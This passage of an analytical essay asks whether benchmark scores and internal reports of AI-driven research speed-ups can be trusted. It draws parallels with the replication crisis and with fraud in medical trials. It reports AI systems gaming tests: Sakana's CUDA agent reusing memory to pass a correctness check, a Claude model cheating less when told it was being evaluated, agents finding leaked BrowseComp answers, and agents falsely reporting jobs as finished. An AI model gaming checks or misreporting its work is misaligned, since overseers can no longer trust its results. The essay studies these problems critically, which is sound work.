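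OpenAI does not estimate how much contamination raised the scores. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, contamination raised its score by about as much as six months of progress at that pace. The effect could be smaller, since a model can guess a missing detail, or larger, since memory may also have helped on the easier problems.

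The trend in scores, however, understated progress. Scores rose more slowly as they approached the ceiling that the faulty tests had created, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken this for a slowdown in AI's progress at programming. On SWE-Bench Pro, the harder test that OpenAI recommended instead, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That test turned out to be faulty too. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation to use the test. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least 10 of the top score's 80 points came from broken tasks. Some of these had such weak tests that an incomplete fix could pass. In the rest, a model would have had to guess an unstated requirement or remember it, although OpenAI's earlier check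 had found much less contamination in this test. The engineers' stricter count of 34% raises the minimum to 14 points. Even if all 14 were false and the early score had no such errors, the score would still have risen 43 points in eight months.

### Answers found during the test

BrowseComp tests how well an agent can track down specific facts, so the agent needs access to the web, where it may also find the test's answers. Anthropic blocks pages known to leak them. In March 2026, a month after it published its results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a better program for detecting cheating and found 11 cases in which a team of Opus 4.6 agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

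METR had no such rerun for its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Anthropic had counted all 11 answers as failures, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The right correction differs from model to model. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also found 11 unintended solutions, but only five of the answers were still correct in the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

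These corrections are far too small to affect any trend. However, they include only the cases that the improved program detected, all of which its predecessor had missed.

### What the corrections say about the trend

| Test | Likely inflation | Time before correction | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | Up to 8 points for small models, almost none for the strongest | About three years | Scale AI, an outside company |
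| Chatbot Arena | Perhaps 10 to 20 rating points from lucky selection | Unknown, at least months | Researchers at a competing company and several universities |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unknown, perhaps 6 points | 18 months | OpenAI, which made the test |
| BrowseComp (Opus 4.6) | 0.24 points | One month | Anthropic, which made the model |

On a reassuring reading, the measurement system works. Fresh questions and audits exposed the errors, most of which were small, and the progress was real. Measures built in different ways also agree with each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into the scale that Epoch AI now uses for its capability index, and found that the best models had improved at a steady rate. A model's position on that scale predicted its METR time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), and a leak in any single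 test could not produce that agreement.

But a bias common to most tests could. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's tasks have published descriptions, and that many of those lasting one to four hours were cybersecurity contests or machine learning jobs. AI companies already train their models for such work, so they could raise the models' time horizons without meaning to. A METR employee's reply showed that the trend is still exponential when other curves replace METR's. That answers a separate complaint about the statistics, but not the one about the tasks. A coauthor of METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

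Corrections may come too late to help. By the time GSM1k appeared, the best models were reporting more than 95% on GSM8k, so the old test had little left to measure. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified only after progress had slowed, to find out why. If disappointing scores prompt audits and pleasing ones don't, inflated results will survive longest when they match expectations. Correction doesn't always depend on outsiders, though. Developers found two of the four problems themselves, sooner than outsiders found the other two, although one of those the developers found was in a test that OpenAI had made and promoted.

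The evidence favors the view that contamination did not greatly distort measures of the pace of frontier AI progress. Contamination did more damage to comparisons between models and to the interpretation of scores near a test's ceiling. The main gap in that evidence is soft contamination, which the usual correction methods would not reveal.

### Where the comparison fails

Anyone who doubts a benchmark score can write new questions and give them to the same model. Scale AI did this with GSM1k, paying about $180,000 to the people who wrote and checked the questions, and tested 63 models on the same set. But to check an agent's claim to have found a better training method, someone has to repeat the experiment. If the work took place inside a company, outsiders may not know that the claim exists.

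Fabricated results can also cause much larger errors than contamination did, because a fabricated finding can be entirely false. Contamination typically added a few points to a score that mostly reflected real ability, and no score can exceed 100%.

A contaminated model behaves the same whether or not it is being checked, but Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when one line of text said the task was measuring agents' behaviour. The checkers may also depend on the model they are checking. Zhang and colleagues wrote their test without AI, but Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk with that model, but warned that staff may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

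False findings should in one respect be easier to catch than inflated benchmark scores, because a useless training method wastes the developer's own money, while an inflated score costs it nothing and may bring in customers. But a large training run can combine many changes at once. If the model turns out slightly worse than predicted, the developer can't tell from that result alone which changes never worked.

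## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters can't see which of a company's training methods worked, but they can try to estimate the methods' combined effect. The usual measure is the acceleration factor, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by its historical pace. At a factor of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the historical pace. An error in this factor distorts a forecast more than an error in a single benchmark score, because the factor determines how quickly the forecast reaches every later milestone. If the forecast includes a feedback loop, the factor also affects how quickly the pace increases.

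Suppose a milestone is four years away at the historical pace. If the pace is now *a* times the historical pace and stays there, AI reaches the milestone in 4/*a* years. If the pace rose from 1 to *a* over the past year and keeps multiplying by *a* every year, the next *T* years bring as much progress as *a*(*a*ᵀ − 1)/ln *a* years at the historical pace, and AI reaches the milestone when that equals 4.

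| Acceleration factor | Time to the milestone if the pace stays constant | Time if the pace keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.4 | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.9 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 2.9 | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |

All four factors in the table come from a single assessment of a single company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published that assessment in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October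 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

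Adding recent internal models to the public ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could reflect a one-off jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, and no lasting change in pace. The internal models rule out a jump alone. However, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the points quite well.

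METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic also gave METR free tokens (units of model usage), which METR used mostly for data analysis, so its assessment of Anthropic probably relied partly on Claude's work.

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

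Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

Nothing suggests that anyone, human or AI, fabricated the data. According to dprkay, the recent trend is 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. To explain the whole increase, test gaming would have had to add about 14 points to the newest models' scores in one year, on many benchmarks at once, without Anthropic or METR noticing. That would be a very large effect, since 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 if the AECI uses Epoch AI's scale. A smaller error is more plausible, and six points would be enough to raise the measured factor from 1.5 to 1.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly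 saturated, so fewer of them can distinguish the strongest models, and gaming on those few would affect the index more.

### The forecasts that changed

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved up their forecasts for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's forecast had been the earliest, with a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters now all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and the METR assessment is their biggest single reason.

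They estimate that, by METR's figures, AI's contribution alone raises the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. (This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here it makes the forecast depend on one number, which selects a small, extreme part of the model's original range. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast became later, because a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than the growth in most of the futures they had kept.

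A more modest reading of METR's figures would have changed few people's estimates. If the overall factor is 1.4 and AI is responsible for half of it on a log scale, AI's contribution is √1.4, or about 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 speed-up that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

The group's other methods gave dates from 2027 to mid-2028. One extends a chart that Anthropic published of how much of its research AI does, and another extends staff members' own estimates of their productivity. These data are different from the AECI, but outsiders can't audit them either, which limits how much independent support they provide.

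Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also made a strong update towards earlier automation, on the explicit condition of taking METR's findings "at face value". Davidson adds that the result would be concerning even if AI contributed little to the speed-up. In that case, either ideas must have been easier to find than people thought, which would also make a feedback loop stronger, or something else, such as hiring, must have increased. A false score would undermine both conclusions, because there would be no speed-up to explain.

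*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a lot for forecasts that include a feedback loop, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks, so forecasters can't judge how well supported the finding is.

### A late reasoning boost

The speed-up could be real even if AI research agents didn't cause it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that this was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, when Anthropic may have been getting the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, the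 training stage that produces reasoning models.

The timing supports this argument. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration after the one from reasoning models, the industry's best scores should have sped up twice, but nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company. The argument also fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are in the redacted evidence, so readers of the public version have no good way to decide between nostalgebraist and METR.

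### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

One claimed speed-up turned out to be partly false. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that the agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common versions. Faster kernels reduce the computing time needed for training and experiments, so Sakana was directly claiming that AI was speeding up AI development.

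Programmers outside the company tried the published code and found serious problems within about a day. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, with help from the company's o3-mini model, reported that one kernel with a supposed 150-fold speed-up was actually three times slower than the original. Sakana's test ran the original program first and left the correct answer in memory. The agent's program could then reuse that memory, and it passed the correctness check without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way to cheat, and began fixing the test and revising its paper.

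Sakana's AI gamed the test, and the company's staff seem to have believed the results. Outsiders could correct them quickly because Sakana had released the code, but they can't check the similar tests that companies run internally. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks new models to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. There is no sign that these results have the same flaw, and Anthropic has had more than a year to learn from Sakana's mistake. But the figures are unaudited, and a loophole in the test would also produce a rising trend if newer models were better at finding it.

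### What staff say about their own productivity

In informal polls on Slack, in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took it more seriously, because a rough calculation from METR's headline figure gives a similar number. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

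1. Overall progress comes from two sources, better methods and more computing power for training. If better methods normally supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a doubling of the total requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
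3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the labour needed to maintain it would be higher still, perhaps 10 times.

The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because each step depends on an uncertain assumption, and Cotra says the answer could be substantially higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If the true overall factor is instead 1.4, with methods supplying half of the growth and AI causing all of the acceleration, then the first step gives 1.8 and the second gives only 3.2.

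People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Much better tools have appeared since, but METR's attempt to repeat the trial failed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected to gain most were therefore missing, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task took.

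Surveys have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in a risk report, criticised its small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated their average productivity gain at fourfold. Redwood Research judged a true fourfold gain very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Such a gain would be worth as much as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

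An agent's false results can inflate self-reported speed-ups even if they are rare. Suppose a job used to take 12 hours and now takes one, but one result in 20 is false and someone later has to redo that job by hand. The average job then takes 1 + 12/20 = 1.6 hours, and the true speed-up is 7.5, not 12. If one result in five is false, the true speed-up is about 3.5. An employee who answers a poll before anyone has found the false results will leave out the time needed to redo those jobs. A given rate of false results reduces a large apparent speed-up by a greater proportion than a small one.

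Some estimates count code, which avoids relying on people's guesses about time. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to conclude that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but nobody other than Kwa did.

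### Pretraining loss

The best evidence that recent progress is real comes from a measure that an agent would find hard to fake. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses the equivalent term log-perplexity and proposes that companies adopt it as a shared measure for safety standards.

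OpenAI gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are average losses per token, measured in natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

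In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A program calculates this number from code in OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of the training data, without using any agent's write-up. If an agent invented an experiment in which a new training method worked, the method would not lower the next model's loss. The calculation also has no grader that the model can fool by sounding confident. Leaks are still possible, because OpenAI's later training data may contain near-copies of the test code, and outsiders can't rerun the calculation. Even so, false results from agents are a poor explanation for the fall.

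The factor of seven is less certain than the fall in loss itself, partly because it compares the recent pace with a very slow earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If loss had really been falling by 0.044 a year over that period instead of 0.022, the recent pace would be only 3.5 times as fast.

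OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have hidden some of the early progress. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not adjust for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token even if the model is just as good. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a loss of 0.90 would become 0.945. That increase of 0.045 is more than half of the total fall of about 0.07 on METR's line from late 2022 to early 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

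Human work could explain much of the recent fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that the curve bends at about the time of OpenAI's model Spud, which the company's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, it fixed those problems in early 2026, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and used its spare computing power for a series of larger training runs. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but argues that METR should have treated it as the default. It is a strong rival to the claim that AI sped up the research, because it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the sudden change. It doesn't support the worry about false results, because the progress would still be entirely real.

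Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Loss reflects only pretraining and misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. A forecaster therefore can't simply replace benchmarks with loss.

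OpenAI's loss began to improve faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a short note that METR published about this mismatch on 5 December. METR hypothesises that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, so a better base model doesn't always lead to a matching rise in benchmark scores. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its usual reports.

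If test gaming were increasingly inflating benchmark scores, those scores should have improved faster while loss, which is much harder to game, stayed on its earlier trend. Instead, in 2026 loss began improving faster and the two benchmark indices did not. This evidence is only indirect, since reinforcement learning affects scores without affecting this loss, and gaming could have propped up scores that would otherwise have slowed. The loss is also OpenAI's, so it can't confirm the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. But the evidence should make a forecaster less suspicious that false results created the appearance of faster progress.

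### Benchmark trends and companies' own work

Naam's comparison of benchmark projections with internal data from OpenAI and Google is the best evidence that forecasts may nevertheless be too high. The factors of 33 and 41, at 80% reliability, compare the same models in both settings, and the gap is wider for the strongest models. Naam estimates a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are only about 12 and 9 minutes.

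A 12-minute time horizon at 80% reliability and a doubling of research speed can both be true, because a researcher can give an agent many short jobs, discard the failures and still save a lot of time. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. The two figures also cover different companies, since Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google and METR's estimate is for Anthropic. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, and criticises the company for publishing too little to show whether it is.

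Undetected cheating could in principle produce a gap this large. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how METR counted the runs in which it had caught the model cheating. But to explain the gap, METR would have to have missed a similar amount of cheating in many models. Naam's own explanation, that real work is messier than test tasks, requires much weaker assumptions. Naam also considers the possibility that some internal jobs were impossible, which would lower the companies' figures even if the benchmarks had no faults.

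False results could even make the gap look too small. If OpenAI or Google counted some jobs as successes because an agent wrongly reported that it had finished them, the true internal time horizons would be shorter than the published ones.

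## What the replication crisis shows about unchecked results

Forecasters who rely on companies' internal figures are trusting results that no outsider has repeated. Scientists long trusted most published findings in the same way, without anyone repeating them. In the 2010s, large teams began repeating old studies and often failed to get the same results. This became known as the replication crisis. It is the fullest record of what happens when people build on unrepeated results, and the usual explanations for it don't require fraud.

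### Repeating published studies

The best-known test, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. The 270 researchers used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and recruited enough participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the reported size. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

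A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the new study can miss a real effect or differ from the original in a way that matters. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted successful replication better than the original team's experience and expertise did, which suggests that a laboratory's reputation is a poor substitute for looking at its data.

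The newest large estimate comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to sociology. They succeeded for 49% of the papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on which of 13 common definitions of success they used.

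The direction of the errors is clearer than their frequency. In 80% of the papers where Tyner and colleagues could compare effect sizes, the replication found a smaller effect than the original. That share would have been about half if the original studies had been as likely to underestimate effects as to overestimate them. This is good evidence that unchecked results can be biased upward on the whole, and the worry about AI research agents depends on such a bias too. However, replication success did not vary significantly with year of publication between 2009 and 2018, so the inflation in this sample looks roughly constant over time, which is the kind that distorts a trend least.

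People who know a field can tell to some extent which findings will replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of human forecasters in SCORE predicted this correctly 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated methods did not predict it consistently, but they were built for a programme that began in 2019, and current models might do better.

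### How honest studies add up to a biased literature

Journals prefer positive findings, and researchers know it. This preference, called publication bias, can make effects look larger than they are across a whole literature, even if every study is honest.

Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10, and many teams each measure it in 100 people. Their estimates will scatter around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With 100 people, a correlation counts as significant only if it exceeds about 0.196, so roughly one team in six will find a significant positive result. If journals publish only those teams, the average published correlation is

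ρ + σ φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (0.196 − ρ)/σ,

where ρ is the true correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. Here that gives 0.25, two and a half times the truth.

| True correlation | Share of teams with a publishable result | Average published correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.23 |
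| 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 85% | 0.33 |

The second row matches the medians from SCORE, although other combinations of sample size and true effect would too. The first row is more troubling because an effect that doesn't exist would appear in the journals at 0.23, almost as large as a real effect of 0.20 would appear. A reader who saw only the published studies could hardly tell a useless idea from a good one.

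Real journals filter results a little less strictly than this, but still strongly. Tyner and colleagues collected all the outcomes reported in 200 papers and estimated that 90% were significant. Much of the filtering happens before papers reach a journal. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans in advance, makes the missing results easier to notice.

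An AI laboratory could produce the same bias without any false reports. If 100 agents each test one idea once, and their manager passes on only the ideas that beat a threshold, the average measured gain among those ideas will be too high. An audit of each agent's files would find nothing wrong, because no agent hid a failed run. As with lucky reruns, the remedy is to test the chosen ideas again and use only the new scores.

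### Boldt's trials of a blood-volume fluid

Most forecasts combine many results, so the closest parallel in medicine is the meta-analysis, which pools several trials into one estimate. More precise trials get more weight. If some of the trials are false, an analyst can remove them and see how much the estimate changes.

Joachim Boldt was an anaesthetist who published many trials of hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors gave to critically ill patients to increase their blood volume. Journals later retracted much of his work for misconduct. *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) pooled the trials that compared this starch with other fluids, first with Boldt's seven trials and then without them.

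| | With Boldt's trials | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,880 | 10,290 |
| Risk of death relative to other fluids | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 95% interval | 1.00 to 1.14 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Extra deaths per 1,000 patients | 12 | 15 |

Removing Boldt's seven trials barely changed the estimate, because they had only 5% of the patients. But it raised the lower end of the confidence interval from 1.00, which would mean no added risk, to 1.02. That would have changed the answer for a doctor who asked only whether the harm was statistically significant. Without those trials, Zarychanski and colleagues also found a 27% higher risk of kidney failure, and they concluded that the fluid's use was not warranted.

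The seven trials may not all have been false. Zarychanski and colleagues dropped them because journals had retracted the same investigator's later research. Other evidence supports the corrected estimate. CRD's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good* (2013), an assessment from the University of York, judged the conclusion reliable and cited a second review, in patients with sepsis, that found more serious adverse events with the fluid. It also listed reviews going back to 1998 that had questioned the fluid. Boldt's trials seem to have obscured the evidence of harm for a while but not reversed it.

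Removing the suspect trials didn't remove every bias. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* describes selective publication of outcomes from another trial of the fluid, in 174 patients with sepsis. An analyst who deletes fabricated results from a pool still has only the results that honest researchers chose to report.

### Ivermectin and the weight of one extreme trial

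A false result can do far more damage if it is extreme. Around the start of 2021, the researcher Andrew Hill presented a meta-analysis of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Paul Sax, an editor who later accepted Hill's paper, describes what happened in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). The first version reported that ivermectin reduced the risk of death by 83%. After Hill's team added more studies, the published version reported a 56% reduction.

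Shortly after publication, outsiders exposed fake data in one of the trials. Hill retracted the paper and reanalysed the evidence by quality. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) reports a risk ratio of 0.08 for the suspect trial and a combined ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.66, for the trials with a low risk of bias. Those trials therefore showed no clear benefit, although they were too small to rule one out.

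A short calculation shows how much one such trial can do. On a logarithmic scale, a pooled estimate is a weighted average:

ln(pooled ratio) = (1 − w) ln(honest ratio) + w ln(false ratio),

where w is the false trial's share of the total weight. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, a trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which the published intervals reveal. Against the low-risk trials, the suspect trial would get only 13% of the weight. It would still pull the pooled ratio from 0.96 to 0.70, so a 4% reduction in deaths would become a 30% reduction.

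The damage a false result does depends on how heavily it is weighted and how far it lies from the honest estimate. An analyst who can check only a few results should therefore start with those that are both heavily weighted and surprising. Mildly false results like Boldt's do less harm individually, but they are harder to spot, and many of them together could shift the estimate as far as one extreme result.

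Hill had tried to check. Sax recalls that Hill was in direct contact with the researchers behind the largest trial, who repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. Asking an AI agent whether it really ran an experiment is a similarly weak check. Hill now recommends that researchers share the data on each patient.

Corrections also took time to reach other researchers. The website that hosted the suspect trial withdrew it on 14 July 2021. Cruciani and colleagues still included the trial in a review of ivermectin that they submitted that August. They explain in a *Correction* to the review that they did not know about the withdrawal.

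### How often a retracted trial changes the answer

Boldt and ivermectin are famous cases, so they may exaggerate the problem. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, looked for every meta-analysis that had included a retracted trial and recalculated 3,902 of them without it. The direction of the pooled effect changed in 8%, its statistical significance changed in 16%, and its size changed by more than half in 16%. These groups overlap. In about four out of five meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance changed.

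Even these figures overstate the bias from false data, because removing any trial from a small pool can change the result. When Xu and colleagues separated the trials by the reason for retraction, removing them reversed the direction of the effect in 8.5% of the meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems and in 8.0% of the others. Some trials in the second group may also have had unreported data problems, but if most of their data were sound, much of the change came from simply having fewer trials.

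Estimates of how much retracted studies affect meta-analyses vary widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one sample of 229 meta-analyses in which removing the retracted studies made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it altered more than half of them.

Xu and colleagues found that the odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high in pools of ten studies as in pools of 20 or more. Some inputs to AI forecasts also rest on few results. METR's chart has few tasks long enough to test the newest models, and there is only one outside assessment of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models.

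Publishing a correction doesn't mean that people will use it. Of the 847 reviews that Xu and colleagues found, 38% came out after at least one of their trials had already been retracted. Reviews with badly distorted conclusions were used in 157 sets of medical guidelines. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of affected reviews were corrected. Forecasters can do better if they regularly recompute their estimates from a live database, but other people can keep citing an old headline number long after its source has changed.

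### A discredited study of AI's effect on research

One discredited study was about AI's effect on the pace of research. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an experiment at a large, unnamed American materials company, which had supposedly given an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists. The paper credited the tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025).

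The paper spread quickly. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025) reports that a witness cited it to Congress in the month it appeared, and that *Nature* highlighted it a few weeks later. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, whose results were surprising but plausible. It found large gains that went mostly to the best scientists, whereas Acemoglu doubted that AI made workers much more productive and Autor hoped AI would narrow the gap between workers.

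The first serious doubts that Dugan and Lahart describe came from an outsider, the computer scientist Charles Elkan, who wrote to the two professors in January 2025 that the technology seemed too good for its supposed date. Elkan also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Both companies have since denied running the experiment or sharing data with Toner-Rodgers. Another warning sign was that the scientists worked in 421 teams in one earlier draft and 221 in another five months later.

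MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT has not published the findings of its review. Dugan and Lahart conclude that Toner-Rodgers apparently invented the whole study, though they report that he told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

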